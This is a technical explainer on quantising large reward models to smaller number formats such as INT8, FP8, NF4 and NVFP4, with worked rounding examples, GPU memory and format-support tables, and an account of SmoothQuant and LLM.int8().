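# Quantising Large Reward Models to Fit Smaller GPUs, and How It Changes Their Judgements

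## What a reward model outputs and what quantisation does to its numbers

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score, which should track how good the answer is. Developers of language models use these scores in place of human ratings, both during training and to choose between several drafts from a finished system. Many of the strongest reward models are large. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) ranked over 100 reward models, and the five highest-ranked models that anyone can download each had 27 or 70 billion weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

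A weight normally takes up 16 bits. At that size, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model fill about 140 GB, far more than a consumer graphics card holds; at 4 bits they fill about 35 GB (Ichikawa, Kimura and colleagues, 2026, *OneComp*). Quantisation converts weights to the smaller size by replacing each one with the nearest value that the smaller format can hold. This changes almost every weight a little, and so changes every score, sometimes enough to reverse which of two answers scores higher. *The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) reports such reversals on 1.1 to 12.3 per cent of benchmark pairs for reward models of up to 8 billion parameters after conversion to 4 bits.

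### Three kinds of scorer

Most reward models start from an ordinary language model, which is a stack of layers called a transformer. The model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list up through the layers. The stack's output is the token's hidden state. A final layer converts the hidden state into one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest logits are the most likely to come next.

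To build a scalar reward model, developers replace that final layer with a scalar head, a layer with a single output. The head multiplies each entry of the last token's hidden state by a separate weight and adds up the products to get the score. *Reward Usages*, a page in the manual for vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, lists scalar reward models under "sequence classification" and gives the Skywork-Reward-V2 series as an example. Shewale and colleagues took most of their evidence from the same series.

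A process reward model scores each step of a solution separately, which is useful in mathematics, where an early mistake can ruin the final answer. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, one of the examples in vLLM's manual, the user puts a special marker token after each step, and the model's output at that marker gives the step's score. A ten-step solution therefore has ten scores, each with its own rounding error, and any rule that combines them into one verdict has to handle all of those errors. Results for scalar models may not carry over to process reward models, which Shewale and colleagues did not test.

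The generative judge keeps the language model's original final layer and gives its verdict as text. Malik and colleagues asked such judges either to pick the best of four answers or to give an absolute rating to one answer at a time. If the judge must write "A" or "B", the verdict depends on which of those two tokens has the higher logit, and the difference between the logits works like a difference between two scores. Shewale and colleagues averaged that difference over both orders of presentation. This is a sensible precaution, because *QLoRA* (2023), by Tim Dettmers and colleagues, reported that GPT-4's verdicts on pairs of chatbots changed with which chatbot came first. Small disturbances to the logits don't change the written verdict unless the difference crosses zero.

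### From scores to preferences

Developers rarely train a scalar reward model on absolute grades. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer marked as chosen and the other as rejected, and fit the scores to those choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. If answer a has score s_a and answer b has score s_b, then

P(a preferred to b) = exp(s_a) / (exp(s_a) + exp(s_b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_a − s_b))).

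Suppose a scores 2.3 and b scores 1.1. The difference is 1.2, and 1/(1 + exp(−1.2)) is about 0.77, so the model predicts that raters would choose a over b about 77% of the time. Adding 100 to both scores changes neither the difference nor the prediction. It doesn't change the training loss either, because log(1 + exp(s_rejected − s_chosen)) also depends only on the difference. For this pair the loss is 0.26 if the raters chose a and 1.46 if they chose b. Training therefore doesn't determine where zero lies, and a score of 2.3 on its own carries no information about quality. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, checked their reward models for gender bias by comparing the scores of paired sentences, because single scores were "not directly meaningful".

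The difference s_a − s_b is the margin. Its sign shows which response is preferred, and its size indicates the degree of confidence, at least where the model is well calibrated. A margin of 0.1 corresponds to a 52 per cent preference, and a margin of 3 to 95 per cent. Bai and colleagues compared such predictions with raters' choices and found that their reward models trained only on helpfulness data matched closely, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. Shewale and colleagues found that the Llama-based models in the Skywork series give smaller margins than the Qwen-based ones, so the same half-point error can be serious in one reward model and trivial in another.

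If quantisation lowered every score by 0.4, no preference would change. Only the part of the error that differs between two answers can change which one scores higher.

How much of the score matters depends on the job:

- In best-of-N sampling a system draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score, so only the top of the ranking counts. Bai and colleagues, who called the method rejection sampling, mostly used N = 16.
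- In preference labelling the reward model stands in for the human who marks one answer as chosen, and only the sign of the margin survives into the data.
- In reinforcement learning the score is the signal that training pushes upwards, and its size matters as well as its order. A uniform shift often drops out even so: in the common variant that Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, write out, each answer's reward counts relative to the average of the other answers to the same prompt.
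- In data filtering developers discard examples that score badly. If they do it with a fixed cut-off, a uniform shift of 0.4 does matter, because it moves examples across the line.

### How the number formats are spaced

Each format below can represent a finite set of values, and rounding moves each weight to one of them. The formats differ in where these values lie.

A floating-point format uses one bit for the sign and divides the rest between an exponent, which selects a power of two, and a mantissa, which selects a position between that power and the next. Values are evenly spaced between 1 and 2, and the spacing doubles at each higher power of two, so large numbers have larger gaps between them than small ones. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 has more exponent bits and therefore a much wider range, while FP16 has three more mantissa bits and therefore eight times as many values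 between consecutive powers of two. The E4M3 variant of FP8, named for its 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits, has only eight values in each of these intervals.

| Format | Exponent / mantissa bits | Spacing | Next value above 1 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 / 7 | 128 values per doubling | 1.0078 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP16 | 5 / 10 | 1,024 values per doubling | 1.00098 | about 66,000 |
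| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 / 3 | 8 values per doubling | 1.125 | 448 |
| INT8 | none | 255 even steps, −127 to 127 | set by the scale | set by the scale |
| INT4 | none | 15 even steps, −7 to 7 | set by the scale | set by the scale |
| NF4 | none | 16 uneven levels, −1 to 1 | set by the scale | set by the scale |

Even the original 16-bit model rounds its scores. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring BF16 values are 0.0625 apart, so two answers whose true scores are 10.01 and 10.03 can receive the same score. Shewale and colleagues used one reward model to score 64 candidate answers per mathematics problem. They found only 32 to 39 distinct scores on a typical problem, and a tie for first place on 12 to 15 per cent of problems. When a quantised model appears to change its choice, it is sometimes only breaking a tie differently.

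E4M3 has a limit for small numbers as well as a maximum of 448. Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022), in *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*, define its smallest full-precision value as 2^−6, about 0.016. Below that, the steps between values stay at 2^−9, about 0.002, and anything smaller than half a step rounds to zero. Many weights are that small, so a conversion program first multiplies them by a factor that moves them into the range E4M3 represents with full precision.

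The integer formats INT8 and INT4 have no exponent. They store evenly spaced whole numbers, which a separate factor, the scale, converts to real values. Even spacing wastes levels when most weights are close to zero, as trained weights generally are, so *QLoRA* introduced NF4 (4-bit NormalFloat). Its 16 levels follow the quantiles of a normal distribution, which puts them close together near zero and far apart at the ends. The first level above zero is 0.080, and the last two are 0.723 and 1. An INT4 grid over the same range has a step of 0.143 everywhere.

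*QLoRA* described NF4 as optimal in the sense that each level would receive the same share of the weights. Yoshida (2023), in *NF4 Isn't Information Theoretically Optimal (and that's Good)*, showed that this cannot be exactly true, because the distribution of the scaled weights depends on how many weights share a scale. He also found that language models performed worse when quantised with codes that do use their levels equally than with NF4, so his correction does not weaken the practical case for NF4.

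### Scales, groups and calibration

To quantise a weight w to an evenly spaced format, a program divides it by the scale s, rounds to the nearest whole number and stores the result. Ichikawa and colleagues give the general rule:

q = clamp(round(w / s) + z), and later ŵ = s × (q − z).

Here q is the stored integer, ŵ is the approximate weight that the model computes with, and "clamp" replaces any integer outside the format's range with the nearest one inside it. The zero point z is the integer that represents zero. It is useful when the values are not symmetrical around zero. To cover −0.1 to 1.4 with the sixteen integers from 0 to 15, the program sets s = 0.1 and z = 1, so no integers are wasted on large negative numbers that never occur. Weights tend to be symmetrical around zero, so their z is usually 0.

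Quantisation moves a weight inside the range by at most half a step, s/2, but it can move a weight outside the range much further. Raising s widens the range but makes every step coarser, a trade-off that *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) describes. One very large weight can therefore reduce the precision of all the weights that share its scale. Having fewer weights share a scale limits this effect. The number of neighbouring weights that share a scale is called the group size. Ichikawa and colleagues give 128 as the common choice, and *QLoRA* used 64 for NF4. Smaller groups fit the weights better but use slightly more memory, because each group needs its own scale. A 16-bit scale for every 128 weights adds an eighth of a bit per weight.

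A model multiplies its weights by activations, the numbers that a particular text produces as it passes through the layers. Weight-only quantisation leaves the activations unchanged. In W4A16, for example, the model stores its weights in 4 bits and expands them to 16 bits just before multiplying them by 16-bit activations. Weight-and-activation quantisation, such as W8A8, stores both in the small format, and a GPU with suitable circuits can multiply them directly. Activations are harder to round well. They change with every input, and Ichikawa and colleagues point to a few channels with values far above the rest, which stretch the scale and leave very few levels for ordinary values.

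Some methods run the model on sample text, called calibration data, to choose their scales or correct their rounding. GPTQ, one of the 4-bit methods, needs calibration data, while plain rounding of weights does not. To calibrate GPTQ, Shewale and colleagues ran 512 pairs of chat answers and 1,200 pairs of answers to school mathematics problems through their reward models.

The methods described so far are all post-training quantisation, which converts a finished model and takes minutes to hours, according to Ichikawa and colleagues. Quantisation-aware training instead rounds the weights on every forward pass during training, so that the optimiser adjusts them to compensate for the rounding. This can take hundreds of GPU-hours. Micikevicius and colleagues simulated training in FP8 from the start, with results close to 16-bit training on language models of up to 175 billion parameters. Those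 models were text generators, and a reward model downloaded in BF16 has not been trained for a smaller format.

### Four weights rounded by hand

A toy reward model has a scalar head with four weights: 0.70, −0.34, 0.12 and 0.46. We quantise them to INT4 as a single group with zero point 0. The largest weight is 0.70 and the largest INT4 integer is 7, so the scale is 0.70 / 7 = 0.10.

| Weight | Weight / scale | Stored integer | Restored weight | Error |
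|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −0.34 | −3.4 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.04 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.46 | 4.6 | 5 | 0.50 | +0.04 |

No error exceeds 0.05, which is half a step. In INT8 the scale would be 0.70 / 127, and no error could exceed 0.003. If the group had a fifth weight of 2.80, the INT4 scale would rise to 0.40, and the original four weights would be rounded to 0.80, −0.40, 0 and 0.40.

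The score is the dot product of the weights and the hidden state, which means that each weight is multiplied by the matching entry of the hidden state and the products are added. Suppose answer a has the hidden state (1.6, 0.5, 2.0, 1.0). With the original weights it scores 1.12 − 0.17 + 0.24 + 0.46 = 1.65. With the restored weights it scores 1.12 − 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.50 = 1.67. The weight errors, each multiplied by the matching entry of the hidden state, changed the score by +0.02, −0.04 and +0.04. These changes partly cancelled, so the score rose by only 0.02.

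| Answer | Hidden state | Original score | INT4 score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1.6, 0.5, 2.0, 1.0) | 1.65 | 1.67 | +0.02 |
| b | (1.0, 1.0, 0.5, 2.5) | 1.57 | 1.70 | +0.13 |
| c | (0.2, 1.0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.09 | 0.14 | +0.05 |

Answer b gains the most because its score depends heavily on the fourth weight, which was rounded up. The margin of a over b goes from 0.08 to −0.03, which reverses the preference, although the Bradley-Terry probability that a is better than b only falls from 0.52 to 0.49. The margin of a over c goes from 1.56 to 1.53, so a is still preferred to c.

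Converting the same weights to NF4, again with one scale for all four, gives roughly 0.700, −0.368, 0.113 and 0.506. Answer a then scores 1.668 and answer b 1.654, so a stays ahead by about 0.01. Two 4-bit conversions of one model can therefore rank two closely scored answers differently, though an example with four invented weights cannot show that NF4 is the better format.

A real model differs mainly in scale. Its dot products have thousands of terms. If the rounding errors are independent, their sum grows with the square root of the number of terms, so 4,096 errors add up to about 64 times the typical one. Rounding also happens throughout the network. Ichikawa and colleagues count seven large weight matrices in each block of a Llama-style transformer, and modern models have roughly 32 to 80 blocks. Each block after the first receives inputs that already contain errors from earlier blocks,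 so errors build up with depth, and the hidden state that reaches the scalar head is slightly inaccurate even if the head stays in 16 bits.

Shewale and colleagues write the quantised margin as m + ε, where m is the 16-bit margin and ε is the accumulated rounding error in one answer's score minus that in the other's. The preference reverses when ε has the opposite sign to m and is larger in size. For a and b above, m was 0.08 and ε was −0.11, so the preference reversed. They treat ε as random noise to describe how it varies from pair to pair, but the rounding itself is deterministic. The restored weights are fixed after conversion, so the model has the same weight errors in every comparison.

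## Working out what fits and which format the GPU can run

A GPU that runs a reward model has to hold the model's weights and the activations of the texts it is scoring. The weights take up most of the memory, and their size follows from a short sum:

memory in GB = (billions of quantised weights × effective bits / 8) + (billions of 16-bit weights × 2).

"Effective bits" means the bits stored per weight, including that weight's share of the scales. The second term accounts for the few layers that most quantisers leave at 16 bits.

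### Counting the bits

An INT4 model uses slightly more than 4 bits per weight. With groups of 128, a 16-bit scale and a 4-bit zero point, the figure is

4 + (16 + 4) / 128 = 4.16 bits.

Without the zero point, which weights rarely need, the figure falls to 4.125.

NF4 normally uses smaller groups of 64 weights, each with a 32-bit scale, which adds half a bit per weight. *QLoRA* reduced this overhead with double quantisation, which rounds the scales to 8 bits and keeps one 32-bit scale for every 256 of these rounded scales. The overhead is then 8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) = 0.127 bits per weight, for a total of about 4.13 bits. Shewale and colleagues used this setting for their NF4 models. With 8-bit weights the overhead is close to zero, because each row of a weight matrix usually shares one scale and is thousands of weights long.

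The largest layer that stays at 16 bits is the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Shewale and colleagues quantised only the linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights, and the recipe in vLLM's *FP8 W8A8* does the same. The scalar head adds very little to the total memory, because in an 8-billion-parameter model it typically has 4,096 weights, which take up 8 kilobytes at 16 bits.

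The table below applies the formula to four published reward models, using the layer sizes their developers give. The 4-bit column assumes 4.16 effective bits. Each cell shows the smallest of four card sizes (16, 24, 48 and 80 GB) that holds the weights with some memory to spare.

| Reward model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 15.1 GB: 24 GB card | 8.2 GB: 16 GB card | 4.9 GB: 16 GB card |
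| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 54.5 GB: 80 GB card | 28.4 GB: 48 GB card | 15.9 GB: 24 GB card |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 143 GB: two 80 GB cards | 72.7 GB: 80 GB card, tightly | 39.0 GB: 48 GB card |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 673 GB: at least nine 80 GB cards | 341 GB: at least five | 182 GB: at least three |

For the 340B model, operators would normally use 16, 8 or 4 cards, because serving programs split each layer evenly between them.

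At 4 bits, the 27B model takes 15.9 GB, which leaves almost nothing for activations on a 16 GB card. Multiplying all 27 billion parameters by 4.16/8 gives only about 14 GB, but the embedding table stays at 16 bits and takes 2.4 GB because this model's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens. The table takes up a larger share of small models, so conversion to 4 bits shrinks the 72B model by a factor of 3.7, the 8B model by 3.1 and the 0.6B model in the Skywork series by only 2.2.

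Scoring needs much less memory for activations than training does, because the GPU can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them. At its widest point, each block of the 8B model produces 24,576 numbers per token, at 2 bytes each, so a batch of 16 answers of 1,024 tokens needs about 0.8 GB. The same batch needs about 1.9 GB in the 72B model. Weight-only quantisation doesn't reduce these figures, but an operator who runs out of memory can score fewer answers at a time.

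### One pass for scoring, many for writing

A scalar reward model reads the prompt and the answer in a single pass through its layers. A model that writes text also reads its prompt in one pass, called prefill, but then makes another pass for every token it writes, called decoding. *Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death?* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2025) explains that the GPU's arithmetic speed typically limits prefill, while its memory speed limits decoding.

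Each pass has to read all the weights from memory, whether it processes one token or ten thousand, while the amount of arithmetic grows with the number of tokens. Modular, an AI infrastructure company, quotes a peak of 1,979 trillion BF16 operations per second for the H100, and twice that for FP8 and INT8. Both are NVIDIA's figures for matrices in which half the entries are zero, so an ordinary model can reach at most half of them, or about 990 trillion in BF16. The H100 reads about 3.35 TB of memory per second.

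The batch of 16 answers contains 16,384 tokens in all. On the 8B model, each token needs two operations (a multiplication and an addition) for each of the 6.95 billion weights in the linear layers. That makes 2.3 × 10^14 operations, which take at least 0.23 seconds in BF16. Reading the same weights takes about 0.004 seconds. Storing them in 4 bits saves about 0.003 seconds of reading, but the GPU then expands them and does the same 16-bit arithmetic, so the batch takes just as long or slightly longer. W8A8 does the arithmetic in 8 bits, which could bring the 0.23 seconds down towards 0.12.

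In BF16 on this card, reading the weights takes as long as the arithmetic at about 300 tokens per pass. With fewer tokens, reading takes longer than the arithmetic. One long answer exceeds 300 tokens, but a decoding pass for a single request handles one token and spends nearly all its time reading weights, so shrinking the weights shortens the pass almost proportionally.

If the program only compares a generative judge's logits for "A" and "B", as Shewale and colleagues did, the judge never decodes, and its speed depends on the same things as a scalar model's. But if the judge writes out its reasoning first, it may decode hundreds of tokens.

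A judge that generates text also needs memory for a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens so that the judge doesn't have to recompute them at every step. For a judge built on Qwen3-8B, the cache takes about 0.15 MB per token. Running 64 comparisons of 2,048 tokens each at once therefore takes 19 GB of cache, about three times the size of the judge's 4-bit weights. Modular points out that quantising the weights doesn't shrink the cache, which has to be quantised separately. A judge whose weights fit comfortably may still have room for only a few comparisons at once.

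### Measured speeds

Kurtić and colleagues used vLLM to time the Llama-3.1 models at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on three types of GPU. Their INT8 format was W8A8 and their INT4 format was W4A16. The table gives some of their results for the 8B model on a single 48 GB A6000. The first two rows show seconds per request, where lower is better, and the other three show requests completed per second, where higher is better.

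| Task | Tokens in / out | BF16 | INT8 | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing code, one request at a time | 256 / 1,024 | 24.5 s | 15.9 s | 9.7 s |
| Documenting code, one request at a time | 768 / 128 | 3.2 s | 2.1 s | 1.4 s |
| Completing code, many requests at once | 256 / 1,024 | 1.5 per s | 2.2 per s | 2.2 per s |
| Documenting code, many requests at once | 768 / 128 | 5.6 per s | 7.7 per s | 5.3 per s |
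| Answering from retrieved documents, many requests at once | 1,024 / 128 | 4.4 per s | 6.1 per s | 4.1 per s |

With one request at a time, INT4 was fastest on every task, as expected if reading the weights from memory takes most of the time. The A6000 reads about 768 GB per second, so reading 15 GB of weights 1,024 times takes about 20 seconds, which accounts for most of the 24.5 seconds BF16 needed to complete the code.

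With many requests at once, INT4 was no longer the fastest format. On the two tasks with long inputs and short outputs, which most resemble scoring, it was slightly slower than BF16, while INT8 was nearly 40% faster than BF16.

The larger models complicate this. With the 70B model on four H100s, the retrieved-documents task ran at 8.0 requests per second in BF16, 14.3 in FP8 and 13.0 in INT4. INT4 saves no arithmetic, so its gain probably comes partly from smaller weights leaving more room for the cache, which lets the server process more requests together. On four A6000s, INT8 raised the 70B model's speed at documenting code from 1.4 to 3.9 requests per second, a larger gain than a doubled arithmetic rate could produce by itself. It is harder to explain why, on four A100s, INT4 beat INT8 by 22.8 requests per second to 15.9 at documenting code but was slower on the other six tasks. Kurtić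 and colleagues tuned each server for BF16 and kept the same settings for the quantised models, which may explain some of the unevenness.

A scalar reward model keeps no cache between steps, so it has less to gain from the freed memory, and the 8B results are probably the better guide to it. This is an inference, because Kurtić and colleagues did not time any reward models and all their tasks included some decoding.

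Shewale and colleagues measured the cost of scoring, but they compared models of different sizes, so their figures don't isolate the effect of quantisation. Scoring with an 8B Skywork model in BF16 cost 5.03 times as much as with the 0.6B model in INT4, although the larger model has about 13 times as many parameters. For a pair from GRM, another family of reward models, the ratio was 1.00, so the quantised model was no cheaper to run. These results suggest that file size is an unreliable guide to scoring speed.

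### Which formats each GPU supports

A GPU without arithmetic circuits for a small format can still use that format for weight-only quantisation. vLLM mostly does this with Marlin, a set of GPU routines for compressed weights.

The table combines the hardware lists in vLLM's *Quantization* and in *Supported AI accelerator model quantization formats* from Red Hat, which sells a supported version of vLLM. The third column lists the formats in which vLLM does the arithmetic, which can be fewer than the chip supports. INT4 here means W4A16, whose arithmetic is always 16-bit.

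| GPU generation | Examples | Arithmetic in the small format | Compressed weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | T4 | INT8 | FP8, NF4, INT4 (lists differ) |
| Ampere | A10, A100, RTX 3090 | INT8 | FP8, INT4, NF4 |
| Ada Lovelace | L4, L40S, RTX 4090 | INT8, FP8 | INT4, NF4 |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | INT8, FP8 | INT4, NF4 |
| Blackwell | B200, B300 | FP8, NVFP4 | INT4 |
| AMD CDNA 2 | MI210 | INT8 (lists differ) | none listed |
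| AMD CDNA 3 | MI300X, MI325X | FP8, INT8 (lists differ) | INT4 (lists differ) |

The sources may differ on Turing only because they date from different times. Red Hat reports that there are no optimised INT4 routines for the T4. An earlier edition of vLLM's *Quantization* also showed no Marlin support for Turing, but the newer edition shows support except for one 4-bit format, MXFP4. Turing cards have no BF16 arithmetic, so a reward model published in BF16 has to run in FP16 there, whatever format its weights are stored in.

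The two lists conflict on AMD cards. Red Hat's includes INT8 for the MI210 and both INT8 and INT4 for the MI300X, while vLLM's marks neither format as supported on AMD. Both lists include FP8 for the MI300X, which makes it the safest choice for that card. AMD's *vLLM V1 performance optimization* (2026) also recommends FP8 or FP4 for its Instinct cards, including the newer MI350X and MI355X, and says this reduces memory use by a factor of two to four.

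vLLM does not support INT8 models on Blackwell GPUs, including workstation cards such as the RTX PRO 6000, where it stops with an error that recommends FP8. Red Hat attributes this to missing routines in vLLM and advises FP8 or NVFP4 instead. An INT8 reward model that runs well on an A100 therefore needs a new conversion for Blackwell, and its scores will change again.

FP8 files move between GPU generations more easily. The same file runs with 8-bit arithmetic on Ada and Hopper and as compressed weights on Turing and Ampere. The two modes don't give identical scores, because only Ada and Hopper also round the activations. vLLM's *Online Quantization* describes a similar fallback for MXFP8, a variant in which every 32 values share a scale. Blackwell GPUs round both weights and activations, and other GPUs round only the weights.

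NVFP4 is NVIDIA's 4-bit floating-point format for Blackwell. Every 16 values share an 8-bit scale, so each weight takes 4.5 bits, and the whole matrix shares one further scale. *Compression Schemes*, a guide to vLLM's companion conversion library, LLM Compressor, describes NVFP4 as a format for activations as well as weights. Blackwell can therefore do the arithmetic in 4 bits, which can speed up one-pass scoring in a way that W4A16 cannot. In practice the model shrinks a little less than 4.5 bits per weight would suggest. Red Hat (2026) measured a reduction of about 3.3 times from BF16 on a 235-billion-parameter text generator, and found that INT4 was smaller still on another model. Shewale and colleagues tested only weight-only formats, so their flip rates don't measure how rounding activations to 4 bits affects a reward model.

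A Blackwell card doesn't guarantee 4-bit arithmetic either. In *Your GPU does not have native support for FP4 computation*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user running a 4-bit model found that vLLM had fallen back to Marlin. The startup log included a warning that this "may degrade performance for compute-heavy workloads", which include scoring long answers in large batches. Operators should check the startup log for this warning before they trust a speed estimate.

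### Choosing a format

For a scalar reward model, the best format to start with is the most precise one that fits. If the 16-bit model fits and runs fast enough, quantising it only adds error to the scores. The next choice is W8A8, which halves the memory the weights need and can also speed up scoring. W4A16 makes sense mainly when W8A8 won't fit, since it rounds the weights more coarsely and may not speed up scoring.

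The same order suits a generative judge that gives a one-token verdict, or one that serves many requests at once. W4A16 is usually the fastest for a judge that writes long verdicts a few at a time. For language models in general, vLLM's *Compression Schemes* similarly recommends W4A16 at low request rates and W8A8 at high rates or for offline work. It recommends INT8 for NVIDIA cards older than Ada and FP8 for Hopper and Blackwell. It doesn't place Ada in either group, but LLM Compressor's guide groups it with the FP8 cards.

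For scalar scoring with the models in the memory table, this leads to the following choices:

- On a 16 GB T4, run the 8B model in INT8. The 27B model doesn't fit in any of the three sizes.
- On a 24 GB card, the 8B model fits at 16 bits. If that is too slow, use INT8 on an RTX 3090 or FP8 on an RTX 4090. The 27B model fits only at 4 bits, with about 8 GB left for activations.
- On a 48 GB card, run the 27B model in INT8 on an A6000 or in FP8 on an L40S. The 72B model needs 4 bits.
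- On an 80 GB card, the 27B model fits at 16 bits. The 72B model fits in INT8 on an A100 or FP8 on an H100, but only about 7 GB remains, so batches must be small. Kurtić and colleagues ran the slightly smaller Llama-3.1-70B on single cards of both types in this way. If the batches turn out too small to be useful, a second card allows the model to stay at 8 bits.

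## Eight-bit formats: INT8 and FP8

Most of the difficulties with W8A8 come from the activations. *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) found that the weights of OPT, a family of language models from Meta, lay in an even range that 8-bit integers cover well, but that a few activation values were about 100 times larger than most others. These outliers leave ordinary values only two or three of the 256 levels.

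A channel is one position in a token's list of activations, and outliers occur in the same few channels. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports about 150,000 outliers, all in the same six channels, when a 6.7-billion-parameter model processed 2,048 tokens. Setting the outlier channels to zero raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 600 to 1,000%. Zeroing the same number of random channels raised it by about 0.1%. A quantiser therefore has to represent the outliers accurately, along with the small values beside them.

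Reward models start from language models and probably inherit their outliers, though the severity varies between model families. Xiao and colleagues found that outliers were generally milder in Llama models than in OPT. Neither paper examined a reward model, and Shewale and colleagues tested only formats that leave activations unquantised, so the evidence on 8-bit activations comes from models that generate text.

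### Plain INT8

The plain route gives each token its own activation scale and each output of a layer its own weight scale. Libraries call these "per-token" and "per-channel" scales, where "channel" means an output channel. Let x_i be a token's activation in input channel i, and w_ij the weight that connects this channel to output j. The program replaces them with integers q_i and r_ij, so that x_i ≈ a × q_i and w_ij ≈ b_j × r_ij. The layer then computes

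y_j ≈ a × b_j × (q_1 × r_1j + q_2 × r_2j + …).

The GPU computes the bracketed sum entirely in integers and applies the two scales once, at the end. This makes INT8 fast, but it also rules out giving each input channel its own activation scale, which would be the obvious fix for outliers. Each product in the sum would then need a different factor, and the fast integer circuits can't apply factors partway through a sum.

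Suppose one token has the activations (0.5, −0.8, 0.3, 60). The scale is 60/127, or about 0.472. Dividing 0.3 by the scale gives 0.64, which rounds to 1 and dequantises to 0.47. The first entry, 0.5, also rounds to 1, so two different activations become identical. The second entry, −0.8, becomes −0.94, and only the outlier keeps its value.

Rounding like this can severely reduce a model's accuracy. On the 66-billion-parameter OPT model, Xiao and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 69.5% over four benchmarks in 16 bits and 32.9% with per-token INT8 activations. When they simulated a separate scale for each input channel, accuracy was 69.4%, so the outlier channels cause almost all of the loss. Dettmers and colleagues found that the damage grew with model size. Quantising with per-token and per-channel scales raised perplexity from 14.43 to 14.98 in a 2.7-billion-parameter model and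 from 12.45 to 16.48 in a 13-billion-parameter model, which then predicted text worse than the quantised 6.7-billion-parameter model.

Other models lose much less. The 176-billion-parameter BLOOM dropped only four points in Xiao and colleagues' tests, even with a single scale for the whole activation matrix. A zero point can also help, because the values in nearly every outlier channel have the same sign. With zero points, the perplexity of Dettmers and colleagues' 13B model rose only to 13.47. vLLM's LLM Compressor supports zero points for INT8 activations.

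### LLM.int8()

LLM.int8() splits each matrix multiplication in two. It uses 16-bit arithmetic for channels that contain an activation larger than 6 in magnitude and INT8 for the rest, then adds the results. In models of up to 13 billion parameters, at most seven channels had such an activation, so more than 99.9% of the values still went through 8-bit arithmetic. In the example, the 60 goes to the 16-bit part. The largest remaining entry is 0.8, so the scale falls to 0.0063 and 0.3 becomes 0.302.

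With this split, the perplexity of the 13B model returned to 12.45, the same as before quantisation. The method needs no calibration data because it finds the outliers while the model runs.

LLM.int8() saves memory but makes most reward models slower. Xiao and colleagues timed four texts of 256 tokens in a single pass through the 13B OPT model on an A100. The pass took 153 milliseconds in FP16, 237 with LLM.int8() and 112 with the fastest version of SmoothQuant. A scalar reward model also works in a single pass with no decoding, so these timings are a better guide to scoring speed than most. Dettmers and colleagues also report that LLM.int8() can slow down models below 6.7 billion parameters, although it roughly doubled the speed of the very large matrix multiplications in a 175B model.

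Batching could make an answer's score depend slightly on which other answers share its batch, which matters more for scores than for text. The program picks the outlier channels from the whole activation matrix, so if a server packs several answers into one matrix, an extreme value in one answer can move a channel to 16 bits for all of them. This follows from the method's definition, but Dettmers and colleagues did not measure the size of the effect.

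### SmoothQuant

SmoothQuant shrinks the outliers before any rounding takes place. It divides the activations in each input channel by a factor f_i and multiplies the weights for that channel by the same factor. Since (x_i / f_i) × (f_i × w_ij) = x_i × w_ij, the layer's output doesn't change. The factor is

f_i = (largest |x_i|)^α / (largest |w_ij|)^(1−α),

where the first maximum covers the calibration texts, the second covers all the weights for channel i, and α sets how much of the range moves into the weights.

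If the largest weight in each of the four channels is 0.5 and the example token supplies the activation maxima, then α = 0.5 gives factors of 1.00, 1.26, 0.77 and 10.95, and the activations become 0.50, −0.63, 0.39 and 5.48. The outlier shrinks from 200 times the size of the smallest entry to 14 times. The INT8 scale falls from 0.472 to 0.043, and the third entry, multiplied back by its factor after quantisation, is 0.301.

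This makes weight quantisation coarser. Weights in the fourth channel now reach 5.48, and because they share a scale with the weights of the other three channels, the step between weight levels grows from 0.004 to 0.043. With α = 1, every activation channel would have a maximum of 1, but the largest weights would be 30 in one channel and 0.15 in another, which would move the original problem from the activations to the weights.

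The best α depends on the model. Xiao and colleagues found that only values between 0.4 and 0.6 worked well on OPT-175B. They used 0.75 for GLM-130B, whose outliers are harder to handle, and values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the Llama-2, Falcon and Mistral models. They measured the activation maxima on 512 random sentences. The division can usually be folded into the preceding layer's parameters in advance, so smoothing adds almost nothing to the running time.

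On OPT-175B, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 66.9% in FP16, 35.5% with plain INT8, and between 66.4% and 66.8% with three versions of SmoothQuant. Individual answers can change even when averages are as close as those of FP16 and SmoothQuant. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) reports that a judge gave 8-bit chat models a different label on 3 to 10% of prompts, while the overall rate stayed the same.

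### INT8 in current libraries

SmoothQuant remains the standard preparation for INT8. The recipe in vLLM's *INT8 W8A8* applies it with α = 0.8, then uses GPTQ to correct the rounding of the weights. It uses 512 sample chats of up to 2,048 tokens, in the chat template the model was trained with. The converted model runs in the plain layout, with per-channel weight scales and per-token activation scales. Only SmoothQuant and GPTQ use the sample chats. The guide says the chats are needed to estimate activation scales, but this model calculates those scales as it runs.

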